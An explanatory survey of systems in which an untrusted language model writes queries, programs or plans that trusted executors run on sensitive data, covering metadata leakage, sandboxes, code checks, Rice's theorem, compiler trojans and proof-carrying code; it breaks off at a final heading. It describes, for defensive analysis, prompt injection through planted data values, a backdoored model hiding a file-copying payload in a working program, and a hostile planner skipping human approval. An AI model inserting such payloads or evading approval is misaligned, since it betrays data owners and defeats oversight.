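# Untrusted AI models that write procedures for trusted systems to run

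## Who writes the procedure, who runs it and who sees the data

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can answer a question about data by reading the data, or it can write a program that computes the answer and leave another system to run it. To write the program, the model often needs only a description of the data, not the records themselves. This appeals to organisations that hold payroll, medical or financial records and want help from a model they do not run themselves.

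The *author model* writes the *procedure*, which can be ordinary code, a database query, a spreadsheet formula, a template or a workflow. The *executor* is the system that runs the procedure on the real data. The *sensitive input* is the data that must not reach the author model or any outsider. The author model gets *metadata* instead, a description of the data such as column names, types and ranges of values. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) instead uses the terms Generator, formula and Executor, and uses "inference boundary" for the line that only metadata may cross.

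The executor is *trusted* in the security engineering sense, meaning that the protection depends on it and breaks if it fails. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model's code must pass a compiler's checks before it runs. The trusted components are the compiler, the system's own library, the runtime that executes the checked code and, if there is one, a local model that handles secret text. The cloud-hosted model is untrusted, as are any code it submits and anything that comes in from outside, such as web pages and tool output. The protection should therefore survive a bug in the cloud model, but a bug in the compiler could break it.

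### A payroll file and a mean salary

Suppose a company keeps a payroll file of 10,000 employees, one row each, with columns for name, department and salary. Someone in finance wants the mean salary. The author model learns the column names and the fact that salaries are numbers. Depending on the software in use, it might write any of these:

| Form | Procedure | Executor |
|---|---|---|
| Database query | `SELECT AVG(salary) FROM payroll;` | Database engine |
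| Spreadsheet formula | `=AVERAGE(C2:C10001)` | Spreadsheet program |
| Report template | `The mean salary is {mean(salary)}.` | Program that fills in the report |
| Workflow step | `tool: average, table: payroll, column: salary` | Workflow engine, which calls the named tool |

All four give the same number, but the languages they are written in differ in how much else they would let an author do. A general-purpose program can attempt anything the account running it is allowed to do, while a workflow step can only call a tool that is already installed. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers database queries less in need of confinement than Python code, because the query language is specialised and databases have their own access rights.

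The labels are less precise than they look, though. The harness in *A Data-Isolated Agent Harness for Analytical Workflows* (Dahl, 2026) stores each analysis as a fixed sequence of tool calls, with no branches or loops between them. One example workflow has three steps, and the second contains a long database query that does all the selection and statistics. Anyone who wants to know what that workflow does has to read the query. Attacks on real products have shown that formulas and templates can also do more than arithmetic.

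### Why the work is split

One reason is that the stronger model is often remote. According to *MaskSQL* (2025), models with fewer than ten billion parameters can typically run on a single graphics processor inside the organisation, but they reason less well than large hosted ones. *Teaching Code Agents to Ask Without Leaking Private Code* (2026) starts from the same trade-off. It has a small local model repair the code and consult a remote expert when it gets stuck. Too much detail in the local model's questions exposes private code, but cutting detail can remove the condition that determines the right fix.

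It is unclear how capable a model each task needs. In a very small test, Pawlak and colleagues gave several models three small programming tasks over one dataset, three times each. An open eight-billion-parameter model running on a laptop passed every time, taking about 23 seconds per program. When the same group had models write programs to extract holdings from bank statements, a smaller model kept choosing rows by keywords in their labels, and the group concluded that complicated layouts may need a larger model. Calculating a mean salary hardly needs a remote model, but reconciling forty payroll formats might.

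The second reason is that the data may have to stay with its owner. Once a prompt reaches a remote provider, its owner loses control over how the provider processes, uses or stores it, and *MaskSQL* notes that privacy law may rule out hosted models on that ground alone. According to figures cited in *NOIR* (2026), a proposal for keeping code generation private, over 80% of companies using cloud-hosted generative AI name data security and leaked intellectual property as major concerns, and nearly 45% report unintended exposure.

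Then there is cost. A stored program is cheaper to rerun than a model. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, measured this on a benchmark where each task is to pick the right function and fill in its arguments. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens, the chunks of text by which providers meter their models, and running it took none. Asking the model directly took 552 tokens every time. The break-even point is the ratio of the two:

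n* = 9,600 / 552 ≈ 17 requests

At 1,000 requests the direct route uses 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many as the stored program. But on these figures, a finance department that asks one short question a month would take almost a year and a half to break even. Longer requests would change the comparison. If the model had to read all 10,000 payroll rows at, say, ten tokens a row, each answer would use 100,000 tokens, and the stored program would use fewer tokens from its first run.

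A stored program also gives the same output for the same input, whereas Trooskens and colleagues found that direct answers repeated only 95% of the time, even with the model's randomness set to zero. But the program also carries on unchanged when the meaning of the data changes. Pawlak and colleagues give the example of a cost column that switches to thousands of dollars. Similarly, if the payroll file moved from annual to monthly salaries, the old procedure would still run, and its answer would be wrong by a factor of twelve without any warning.

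### Two kinds of distrust

An author model raises a *confidentiality* concern about what it may see and an *integrity* concern about what its output may do once the executor runs it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data confidentiality as the protection of sensitive information from unauthorised access and disclosure, and an integrity violation as forcing an AI system to misperform so that its outputs serve an attacker. The second definition is too narrow for procedures, because a program can do damage without an attacker if the author model makes a mistake.

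In the payroll example, the company sends the author model only three column names. The model returns a program that opens the file, computes the mean correctly, prints it, and then copies the whole file to a folder that outsiders can read. The model did not need to see any salaries to write this program, because an instruction to copy a file is the same whatever the file contains. The executor needs permission to open the file to compute the mean, and the program runs with that permission. Hiding the file from the author model therefore protects it only while the model is writing the program. If the model's operator can read the folder, the company has also lost the confidentiality it set out to keep.

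Pawlak and colleagues designed their system to keep the data away from the model, but they still hold that running generated code on real data requires a *sandbox*, an environment that restricts which files, networks and other resources a program can reach. By one definition under NIST's *Sandbox*, a program in a sandbox usually has no access to the file system or the network. Pawlak and colleagues' sandbox has no direct network connection, and every outside call goes through a gateway with a list of permitted services. They add that a person can read the code before it runs, but that nobody can expect users to review every program.

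Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an example close to the payroll one, an assistant that answers requests such as "Show the distribution of salaries in department C". Their design keeps the contents of the database away from the model, so text hidden in the database cannot influence it. A user's own request can still lead the model to write harmful Python, so they add a sandbox. They warn that information can still leak through the analysis and the charts it produces. Each measure leaves some risk in place, which is a good reason to be suspicious of claims that any single safeguard makes the arrangement safe.

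### Four reasons to distrust an author

The most ordinary reason to distrust the author model is that it makes mistakes. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that even a well-intentioned model is an unreliable programmer. Some errors are harder to catch when the model can't see the data. Dahl's system lets the model test its steps on an empty database, but Dahl points out that a join, which matches rows from two tables, can look fine when it returns nothing and then duplicate records on real data. In the payroll case, an employee listed under two departments would count twice in the mean.

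Some mistakes are worse than a wrong number because they create a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use. A flaw can be a vulnerability whether or not its author intended it. Several of NIST's definitions of the term cover weaknesses that someone may exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. The main evidence on mistakes comes from benchmarks that count security flaws in generated code and from studies of code that companies have shipped.

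A second reason is that the author model's operator may be curious about the customers, even if the model writes flawless programs. *NOIR* tries to hide both the prompt and the generated code from the cloud host, because both can reveal information. For example, a request for the mean salary of staff on long-term sick leave reveals what the company is looking into, even if the company never shares any salary figures. Dahl observes that a user who sees a private result and then asks for a revised analysis may also let the provider infer the result. The relevant evidence is what prototypes send to the model and how much metadata and results reveal.

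Honest models with honest operators can still go wrong through *prompt injection*, in which a model reads text that contains instructions and wrongly follows them. NIST describes the underlying weakness as joining untrusted input to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. Someone could type a sentence addressed to AI systems into the department field of the payroll file. An author model that receives only column names will never read it, but the software of Pawlak and colleagues sends the full list of values for any text column with at most 50 distinct ones, and three sample values for others. A planted sentence could presumably reach the model in such a list. The most direct evidence of this risk comes from attacks that researchers have demonstrated on products.

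The last reason is that the author model may do harm, either because of how someone trained it or because it has developed a tendency to. A *backdoored model* behaves normally until a chosen cue, the trigger, appears. Under NIST's definition of a *trojan*, the trigger must also be rare in normal use, or people would notice. Such a model could put a *hidden payload*, an unrequested harmful function, in a procedure that otherwise works. NIST's older term for a program like this is *trojan horse*. Under one of its definitions, the hidden function sometimes exploits the legitimate authorisations of whoever runs the program, as the payroll program does when it copies the file. Odersky and colleagues design for this case by assuming that the cloud model may be an attacker's full accomplice.

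Experiments that test whether people or tools find flaws researchers planted on purpose are relevant to this last reason. Counts of honest mistakes provide little evidence about it, and a low count is not reassuring, because an author that wants a flaw to survive can choose one that reviewers tend to miss.

Some protections work regardless of why the model is untrusted. A sandbox blocks a forbidden network connection whether the program opens it by mistake or by design, and Zhao and colleagues argue that their guarantees from checking code before it runs likewise hold whether the model is honest or hostile. Proofs about programs and methods of confinement therefore help against mistakes, injection and ill intent. They do less against a curious operator, who learns from the request before any program exists. They also don't generally establish that the answer is right. For example, a compiler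 that checks only that the result is a number will accept a program that computes the median salary when the user wanted the mean.

### Three questions for the evidence

The first question is whether the procedure does what the user asked. For the payroll file, that means computing the mean of 10,000 salaries with each employee counted once. Tests with known answers can help, but a correct mean would not have exposed the copied file in the example above. The second question is therefore whether the procedure does anything else. It might write a file, open a connection or change a record, either immediately or at a later date. Showing that a procedure has no side effects is much harder than showing that it computes the right average.

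The third is what the result reveals. A mean salary over 10,000 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but the mean for a department with one member is that person's salary. Two means that look harmless separately can also reveal a salary when combined. If m₁ is the mean over all 10,000 employees and m₂ is the mean with one person left out, that person earns 10,000·m₁ − 9,999·m₂, even though both procedures did exactly what the user asked.

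## Systems in which the model writes a procedure without seeing the data

Text-to-SQL is the oldest and best-studied version of this arrangement. The model receives a question in plain English and the database's *schema*, which lists each table's columns and their types. It returns a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the database engine runs it.

The rows stay in the database, but a user's question can still reveal data to the model. For example, asking what Maria Lopez earns gives the model an employee's name. *MaskSQL* masks such values before sending the prompt to the model. Pawlak and colleagues describe a similar system for knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. It masks the sensitive values in a question, has the model write the query, and then puts the real values back.

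Newer systems let the model write programs, report templates and plans as well as queries. They differ in how much description of the data the model receives and in what it gets back after the procedure runs.

### From a table of bird strikes to a stored program

Pawlak and colleagues extend text-to-SQL to programs of any kind. They explain their design with a public table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife, which US airports filed between 1990 and 2002. The table has 14 columns and takes up 1.2 MB. In their example, a user wants to know which five species caused the highest total damage cost and how many strikes each accounts for.

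Software on the user's machine first builds metadata describing the table. The metadata, including number ranges and lists of text values, is 4,018 bytes, or about 1,000 tokens. The table is 302 times as large. The model receives the metadata, the user's question and a note on the programming environment.

It returns a short JavaScript program that goes through the rows, keeps a running count and cost for each species, sorts the species by cost and keeps the top five. The program also names the two columns it depends on. As a database query, the same analysis would look like this:

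```sql
SELECT "Wildlife Species", COUNT(*) AS strikes,
       SUM("Cost Total $") AS cost
FROM birdstrikes
GROUP BY "Wildlife Species"
ORDER BY cost DESC
LIMIT 5;
```

The program runs in an isolated part of the user's browser page and shows the user, but not the model, a ranking of birds by the cost of the damage from their strikes. Canada geese come first, with $15.4 million of damage from only 190 strikes. Unidentified medium-sized birds were involved in 3,372 strikes, which caused $4.2 million of damage.

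The user can then read the program and save it. A careful reader would notice that it counts an empty cost as zero. This doesn't affect a total, but a payroll program that treated missing salaries as zero would report too low a mean. When next year's reports arrive, the software checks that the two columns are present and runs the saved program without contacting the model. Medical researchers already worked similarly with DataSHIELD and OpenSAFELY, which run an analysis where the records are held instead of sending the records to the analyst.

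### When a description is not enough

In the small test where an eight-billion-parameter model on a laptop passed all nine trials, Google's hosted Gemini 3.5 Flash failed three of its nine. Gemini 3 Flash failed one trial at its default reasoning setting and none at a lower setting. Each task was attempted only three times, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The test was also lenient. One task asked for a series of totals, and a program passed if its series summed to within 0.5% of the total in the data. Another asked for a trend line, and any finite slope within set bounds passed, so a program with the wrong slope could pass. The last asked for a change to an earlier program, and the new version only had to be complete and run. Pawlak and colleagues believe from experience that code written from metadata is often as good as an answer from a model that reads the data,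 but they say they have not measured when this holds.

The design doesn't suit tasks such as summarising free text or judging the tone of a complaint, because a program can't do them unless it calls a model that reads the text. Documents are a middle case, because their layout is hard to describe without showing the model an example. For bank statements, Pawlak and colleagues send the model the full text of one sample statement. The model writes a program that extracts the holdings, and later statements with the same layout never leave the organisation. Their customer chose its own non-critical statements as samples.

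A saved program may also still be in use after the description that the model wrote it from is out of date. If someone renames a column, the check on column names stops the program before it produces a wrong result. But the check misses any change that leaves the column names the same. Pawlak and colleagues' examples of such changes are changed units, new categories that belong with an old one, values outside the intervals that a program uses for grouping, and redefined status codes.

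They suggest keeping the original metadata and comparing it with metadata from each new file, but they have not evaluated the idea. The comparison would probably catch the payroll file that switched from annual to monthly salaries, since the salary range would drop sharply. It would miss a redefined status code if the list of codes stayed the same.

### Queries with a report template around them

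Users often want a paragraph rather than a table of figures. In *FACTS* (Yuan, Shabani and Liu, 2025), a model writes SQL queries that fetch the figures and a template that turns the query results into prose. The template is written in Jinja2, a language for text with slots and simple logic. An analyst who needs the same summary of gross income for each of ten years can generate the queries and template once and run them on all ten tables, provided that the tables have identical schemas.

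The author model works in three stages. It first drafts questions and filtering rules, such as leaving out expense transactions, to make the request more specific. It then writes the SQL, which runs locally, and revises it if the query fails or returns nothing. Finally, it writes the template, which must match the columns the query returns. At each stage, three models vote on the draft, and their objections go back to the author model.

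Yuan and colleagues tested their system on three public benchmarks with nearly 3,700 questions in total. They scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary, using three standard measures. Compared with eight earlier methods that all show the model the table's contents, their system ranked first on six of the nine scores and second on the other three. So hiding the rows did not obviously hurt the summaries.

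The comparison makes the design look somewhat better than it is, because the voting panel included stronger models than the one the rival methods used. When Yuan and colleagues used that same model, GPT-4o-mini, for all three panel members, their system beat the strongest rival on four scores, tied on one and lost on four. That is still a respectable result for a system in which the procedure's writer isn't supposed to see any rows of the data.

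A summary can overlap with a reference and still contain wrong numbers, so Yuan and colleagues also had people check 200 examples. The query results were correct in 94% of cases, and 98% of the templates reported the results faithfully. Multiplying the two gives about 92%, so roughly one summary in twelve contained an error. The panel had approved those queries. Its reported error rate of 3% is an average over two stages, and no errors turned up in the first. The panel's error rate for the queries was about 6%.

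Feedback from trial runs made a large difference. On the benchmark with several tables per question, 83.2% of a model's queries ran without an error when it wrote everything in a single attempt, and all of them ran with the full process. This is a problem for any system that hides data from the program's author, because the most useful feedback comes from running the program on the real data.

### What leaks through descriptions and error messages

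Metadata contains real values from the data. The bird-strike description gives the highest total cost as $7,043,545, which is the exact cost of a single strike. In a payroll file, the top of the salary range is one person's salary, and most employees could guess whose. A short table exposes more, because the list of distinct values may be the entire column.

Pawlak and colleagues found that metadata was 302 times smaller than the bird-strike table but only 21 times smaller than a table with 187 rows. The ratio grows with the number of rows because a range takes up the same space however many values it covers. These ratios do not measure how much sensitive information the metadata reveals, since even a very small description can contain the number that the owner most wanted to hide.

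Error messages are a less obvious way for private data to reach the model. For example, a payroll cell might contain "disputed, see HR file" instead of a salary. A program that tries to read the cell as a number will fail, and the error message may quote the cell. If the software forwards that message so that the model can fix its program, the model will see the private note. Logs carry the same risk, and because the model decides what its program logs, a hostile model could have the program log any data it can read.

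Pawlak and colleagues return syntax errors to the model automatically, which is fairly safe because they concern the code, not the data. The model receives run-time logs and samples of output only if the application's developer allows it. Pawlak and colleagues would like to remove sensitive values from the logs first, but their software does not do so yet.

The privacy claim in *FACTS* is harder to accept. Yuan and colleagues state that no query results reach the language models, but they also describe passing error traces and query outputs to the voting panel, which finally judges the finished summary. One of their example templates lists the three customers with the largest savings and their balances, so the panel would have to read those names and balances to judge the summary. The finished template can run without any model, which limits the exposure to the tables used while writing it.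 A bank would still want to use invented records at the writing stage.

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to save money on long documents. A remote model writes a Python function without reading the document, and the function splits the document into small jobs for a model on the user's own device. Privacy isn't the goal, so the local model's answers go back to the remote model, each with an explanation and a citation from the text. The only filter drops jobs for which the local model had no answer.

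The system built by Narayan and colleagues cut the cost of the remote model by a factor of 5.7 while keeping 97.9% of its accuracy. An earlier version, in which the two models chatted, cut the cost by a factor of 30.4 but closed only 87% of the gap between the local and remote models. The researchers say they do not address privacy. As in the other systems, the code goes to the data, but passages from a patient's notes could well reach the remote provider.

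### Hiding the question as well

Even a system that returned no results to the model would still need to send it a request, which can itself reveal sensitive information. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a request reveals after all the sensitive values are removed, in *Ask Without Telling*. In one example, a health authority must divide scarce medical supplies among hospitals. Its request still suggests a public-health emergency after the names and quantities are removed. Over 100 tasks, a cloud model's first guess at the setting or purpose of such stripped requests was right 93–99% of the time.

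Their remedy is to have a local model disguise the problem. The local model restates it as mathematics and then as a different story, in which hospitals become computing jobs and medical supplies become processors. It can also hide the type of calculation by turning the allocation problem into a search for the cheapest route through a network. The cloud model solves the disguised problem, and the local model translates the solution back and runs it.

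When both the setting and the calculation were disguised, the first guess was never right. The local models still solved every task with the cloud model's help, but they needed about seven rounds of consultation instead of one, and roughly four to five times as many tokens. However, the guesser was the same cloud model that gave the advice, and it had only the conversation as evidence. A real provider usually knows who its customer is, and a curious employee might become suspicious if a regional health authority asked about network routing.

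*RECAST* (Pei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) disguises the data instead of withholding it. A local model changes the topic and names in a chart, a recording or a text, and replaces most of the numbers. The remote model then writes a program and marks each number it took from the disguised source. Local software restores the original numbers before the program runs.

The substitutes keep the order of numbers of similar size but not their differences or ratios. The remote model may therefore pick the wrong pair if it tries to work out which two bars in a chart are furthest apart instead of leaving that to the program. On 4,000 questions about charts and recordings, accuracy was 75.1%, compared with about 81% for the same remote model with the original material. An automated audit found source content in 7.95% of the requests. That rate seems high for medical records, though it may be tolerable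 for sales charts.

### Plans over an abstract copy

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, deal with a harder case than a table. A coding assistant in the cloud normally reads a project's files in order to plan work on them, and those files can contain passwords and customer details. In their system, the cloud model plans from an abstract copy that local software makes in four steps:

1. It sorts each item into a broad type, such as code file, log or document, and notes what someone could use it for.
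2. It removes recognisable secrets and identifiers, including names, keys and file paths.
3. It replaces exact values with coarse ones, so that a file size becomes "small", "medium" or "large".
4. It fits what is left into a fixed form that has no field for free text.

Suppose a developer asks for a security review of a login module and a comparison with the payment module. The cloud model receives two anonymous code files labelled "authentication module" and "payment module", an item labelled as a container of secrets, and the links between them. It also receives a list of permitted operations, such as auditing or comparing files. It returns a plan made up of those operations and never writes its own code.

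A local gatekeeper checks that each step of the plan uses an operation allowed for that type of file and would not reveal too much about the file. Some steps also need a person's approval. The gatekeeper then runs the operation on the real files and reduces the result to the same coarse form before the cloud model receives it.

The gatekeeper keeps a *disclosure budget* for each file. Disclosing the file's type adds 0.5 to its total, disclosing its role in the project adds 2, and disclosing a link to another file adds 3. When the total reaches the file's limit, the gatekeeper discloses nothing more about the file to the cloud model.

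Yu and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented tasks in ten domains, including debugging, document review and database administration, with four cloud models as planners. None of the planted secrets appeared in anything the planners received, even when the researchers switched off the step that removes secrets. This follows from the design, since a form without free text has nowhere to put a password. By comparison, software that removes secrets by pattern matching let 16.5% through overall, and 88% in coding tasks.

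The planning score measures how closely the operations in the approved part of each plan match a list of expected operations, with 1 being a perfect match. It does not measure whether the task succeeded.

| Planner | Score with all files visible | Score with the abstract copy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.808 | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.689 | 17.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 1.2% |
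| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.810 | 2.9% |

Yu and colleagues report a utility loss of less than 2.2%, measured by switching off individual privacy steps while the planner still works from an abstract copy. Compared with having full access to the files, three of the four planners lost more than 2.2%, and Gemini lost far more. All four still did better than the best small model working locally, which scored 0.567.

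An attacker can also identify a file by combining coarse labels. In another experiment, an attacker who already knew what the fifteen candidate files looked like tried to match an abstract description to the right one. Random guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. The attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time with only the file's type and 94.1% with all the descriptive fields. The disclosure budget was off in this experiment, so the results are a good reason to have a budget but don't measure how well it works. In a long session of 58 tasks, the planners used up the budgets in every domain.

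All of this concerns a planner that Yu and colleagues describe as honest but curious, meaning that it follows the rules and writes reasonable plans but tries to learn what it can from what it sees. They argue that the gatekeeper would also contain a planner that overreached, and the fixed list of operations should help, but they did not test the gatekeeper on harmful plans. In their published procedure, whether a step needs human approval depends on a note attached to it, which the planner writes as part of the plan. A hostile planner could presumably avoid approval by leaving out the note, unless a separate local rule required approval anyway.

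### Checks on the program itself

Trooskens and colleagues pay more attention to what the model writes. Their system is for business workflows such as insurance approvals, and most of its code comes from templates that people have already tested. The model fills in functions of 20 to 50 lines. Each finished program must then pass four stages before anyone uses it:

1. A security scan looks for known types of flaw, such as code that would let an attacker alter a database query.
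2. A syntax stage checks that the program is well formed and uses its data types consistently.
3. The program runs in a sandbox on test data.
4. Its outputs must match known correct answers.

If a program fails, the model receives the error and tries again. On the benchmark of 400 function-calling tasks, every program passed the syntax and trial-run stages, but 16 gave wrong answers in the last stage. Without that stage, those 16 would have gone into use and run without errors. The 96% success rate therefore depends on someone having the right answers in advance, which is realistic for an insurance form but less realistic for a new question.

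The security scan did less well. Trooskens and colleagues tested it on 20 programs with known vulnerabilities and 20 harmless ones. It caught 15 of the vulnerable programs and raised no false alarms. Their abstract reports this as 87.5% accuracy (35 of 40), but the scan missed a quarter of the vulnerable programs, which matters more to someone deciding whether to run a program on payroll data. A separate check for leaked prompts caught only 12.5% of cases, which they attribute to their simulated test.

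Their case for the system relies heavily on cost. For a million transactions a month, they estimate $555 with stored programs and $22,000 with a model answering each request. Servers account for $500 of each figure. The remaining $55 in the stored-program estimate pays for writing programs. At the prices they list, a 9,600-token program costs at most 72 cents, so $55 would cover at least 76 programs. The lead authors work for XY.AI Labs, a company in this business, so an independent estimate would be useful.

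The savings shrink when the task involves reading documents. On a set of 5,680 invoices, programs using fixed text patterns got 20.3% of the key fields right. Programs that called a model for each extraction reached 80%, the same as asking the model directly. But then the model reads every invoice, so it is no longer separated from the data, and the danger of hidden instructions returns. In an insurance example, a model reads a patient's chart and reports whether the patient has diabetes, and a fixed rule then approves or refuses the drug. The system can check that the model answered yes or no, but not whether the answer is correct.

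Another approach is to keep model-written code out of the executor. In *PlanCompiler* (2026), the model writes only a plan. After a validator checks the plan, a compiler assembles the program by copying prewritten templates unchanged and adding the values the model supplied. Similarly, for simple questions, Pawlak and colleagues have the model fill in a short specification that fixed software carries out. They used this method for a dashboard of city statistics, and they say it needs no sandbox because nothing from the model runs as code. The drawback is that users can only ask for what the developers anticipated.

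### Which kind of distrust each design tests

| Design | What the author sees | What it writes | Checks before use | What returns to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawlak and colleagues | Column names, types, ranges and some values; for documents, one full sample | A program, or a specification for fixed software | Syntax; required columns present | Syntax errors; logs and output samples if the developer allows |
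| Yuan and colleagues | Schema and question | SQL queries and a text template | Trial run on the table; vote by three models | Errors, plus feedback from models that may see results |
| Yu and colleagues | Coarse labels for files and the links between them | A plan made of permitted operations | Permitted operation; disclosure budget; human approval for some steps | Results reduced to coarse labels |
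| Trooskens and colleagues | A written specification of the workflow | Short functions inside tested templates | Security scan, syntax, sandboxed trial, known answers | Errors from failed checks |
| Narayan and colleagues | The question | A function that splits a document into jobs | No separate checking step | Answers with explanations and citations |

Most of the testing concerns confidentiality. Yu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Pei and colleagues all measured what a curious provider could learn, and their results include both failures and successes. Pawlak and colleagues measured only the size of the metadata. Yuan and colleagues tested whether summaries were accurate but assumed that the design ensured privacy, and the inconsistency over query results matters for that assumption. Narayan and colleagues tested neither kind of distrust.

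There is much less evidence on integrity. Trooskens and colleagues come closest to testing it with their 20 vulnerable programs, but the scan checks for familiar coding flaws, which a malicious model could avoid. No study in this group had a backdoored model write the procedure or planted a hidden payload to see whether the system would stop it.

The payroll program that computes the right mean and then copies the file would pass the comparison with known answers, and a scan for familiar flaws might well miss an ordinary copy command. The sandbox of Pawlak and colleagues should stop the file from leaving, if it works as intended. A planner limited to a list of operations could not include the copy in its plan unless someone had put copying on the list. In the system of Yuan and colleagues, the query runs on the real table before the panel votes on it. That is harmless if the query only reads,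 but if it could change or export records, the vote would come too late to prevent that.

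## What can be proved about a program before it runs

The prototypes described so far mostly tested a program on sample data or scanned it for known flaws. Before letting a program open its payroll file, a company would want stronger assurance that the program can't copy the file anywhere. No method can determine this correctly for every possible program, but computer scientists can still get strong guarantees, mostly by restricting which programs they accept.

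### Why no checker is right about every program

Suppose the company had a checker that could read any program and decide correctly whether it would ever copy the payroll file to a public folder. Someone could then use the checker to answer an unrelated question. Take any program `a` and any input `i`, and wrap them like this:

```python
def t():
    simulate(a, i)                  # might never finish
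    copy(payroll, public_folder)
```

The first line of `t` runs `a` in a simulation, so `a` cannot affect real files. The second line copies the payroll, and `t` reaches it if and only if `a` finishes. A checker that is always right about whether `t` copies the payroll is therefore also always right about whether `a` finishes.

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a program will finish, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in every case. If one did, a programmer could use it to write a second program that takes a program's text and checks whether that program would finish when given its own text. The second program would then run forever if the answer was yes and finish if it was no. Given its own text, it would finish exactly when the checker's answer was that it wouldn't. So a perfect halting checker can't exist, and neither can a perfect payroll checker.

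Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that if some programs' sets of outputs have a property and others' lack it, no method can decide for every program whether its set of outputs has that property. The theorem covers only outputs, but the argument about `t` also covers side effects such as copying a file.

Banning programs that might run for ever doesn't help. Rice showed that the result still holds when every program considered finishes on every input. For example, a version of `t` could take a number n, simulate `a` for n steps, and copy the payroll if `a` has finished by then. This version always stops, but whether it copies the payroll for some n still depends on whether `a` ever finishes.

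The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong. Rice noted that special methods exist for particular functions, and most payroll procedures look nothing like `t`. A scanner that passes everything it doesn't recognise will miss some payloads, but a stricter checker can refuse everything it can't show to be harmless, so that it errs only by refusing harmless procedures.

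Hidden payloads are also difficult to identify, because a payload is by definition something the user didn't request. A program that copies the payroll file to a backup folder may be doing its job or stealing data, and a reader can't tell which from the program's text alone.

### When the compiler is the problem

Checking a program's source code isn't enough if the compiler, which translates that code into machine instructions, adds instructions that the source doesn't call for. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how this could happen without leaving any trace in the source.

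The C compiler was written in C, so each version compiled the next. Thompson started with a harmless consequence. To add a symbol for the vertical tab character, he had to put its code number, 11, in the compiler's source once. He could then replace the number with the symbol itself, and the compiler would still produce 11, although the number was no longer anywhere in the source.

Thompson then used the same trick for a Trojan horse. He changed the compiler to recognise the Unix login program and add a password he knew, and to recognise its own source and put both changes back in. Once he had compiled and installed this version, he could restore the original source. From then on, compiling the clean compiler source would produce another compromised compiler, which would add his password to the login program even though that program's source was also clean. He concluded that "You can't trust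 code that you did not totally create yourself."

In the payroll example, this would be an attack on the executor. A proof that the source code the author model wrote is harmless would be of little use if the compiler added an instruction to copy the file. Odersky and colleagues therefore list the compiler among the parts of their system that they have to trust.

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a reply, based on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. It needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler supposedly compiled itself, the steps are:

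1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same source again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The new compiler will probably contain different machine instructions from the suspect one, because a second compiler produced it. But if the new and suspect compilers are both faithful translations of the same source, they behave the same way and should compile that source into identical output. A Trojan horse in the suspect compiler would make the outputs differ, unless the second compiler carried a matching one.

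Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small Lisp compiler corrupted on purpose. The second compiler can be slow and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect the test. The suspect compiler has to produce the same output every time, and its supplier needs good records of how it was built. Wheeler found that many organisations couldn't reproduce their own executables.

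A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source. Someone still has to check that the source is harmless, and must do the same for any program the author model writes.

### Making the author supply the proof

A strict checker can leave the hard work to the author: either the program arrives with evidence that it is safe, or it doesn't run. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, turned this into a working method:

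1. The recipient publishes a *safety policy*, which lists the operations a program may perform, the conditions for each, and what must be true when the program starts and ends.
2. The author writes a program and gives each loop an *invariant*, a statement that is true every time the loop comes round.
3. A fixed procedure works through the program and produces a logical formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
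4. The author proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
5. The recipient works out the formula again from the program it received. A small checker then confirms that the proof is valid and proves that formula, and the program can run without further checks.

For example, suppose a program adds up n salaries, numbered from 0 to n − 1. The policy lets it read salary number i only if 0 ≤ i < n. The loop starts at i = 0, continues while i < n, and adds 1 to i after each salary. A suitable invariant is 0 ≤ i ≤ n, and the verification condition has three parts:

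- At the start, 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n.
- If 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i < n, so the program may read the salary.
- If 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n, then 0 ≤ i + 1 ≤ n, so the invariant still holds the next time round.

All three are true. Suppose the author makes a common mistake and writes the loop to continue while i ≤ n. The second part would then also have to hold for i = n, and it doesn't. No valid proof exists, so the recipient refuses the program, which would have read whatever came after the last salary in memory.

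The recipient doesn't have to trust the program's author or the tool that found the proof. An untrusted model could write both the program and the proof, because a bad proof fails the check. If someone tampers with either one in transit, the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The recipient does have to trust the policy, the procedure that produces the formula and the proof checker. Necula described the core of the checker as a couple of pages of code.

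Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tried the method on packet filters, small programs that pick out network messages inside an operating system. Each program's proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds to check and had to be checked only once. According to Necula, the filters ran ten times faster than equivalents in a popular interpreted language because they were hand-tuned in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions.

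These filters were an easy case, because their code could only jump forwards and so contained no loops. In general, finding strong enough invariants is very hard, and Necula thought the approach was unlikely to scale to programs of realistic size. He hoped that compilers would produce the proofs as they translated the code.

A policy also protects only against what it covers. A rule about which memory a program may read would not stop the payroll program from copying the file. To prevent that, the company would need rules about opening and writing files.

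### What an outsider can learn from the output

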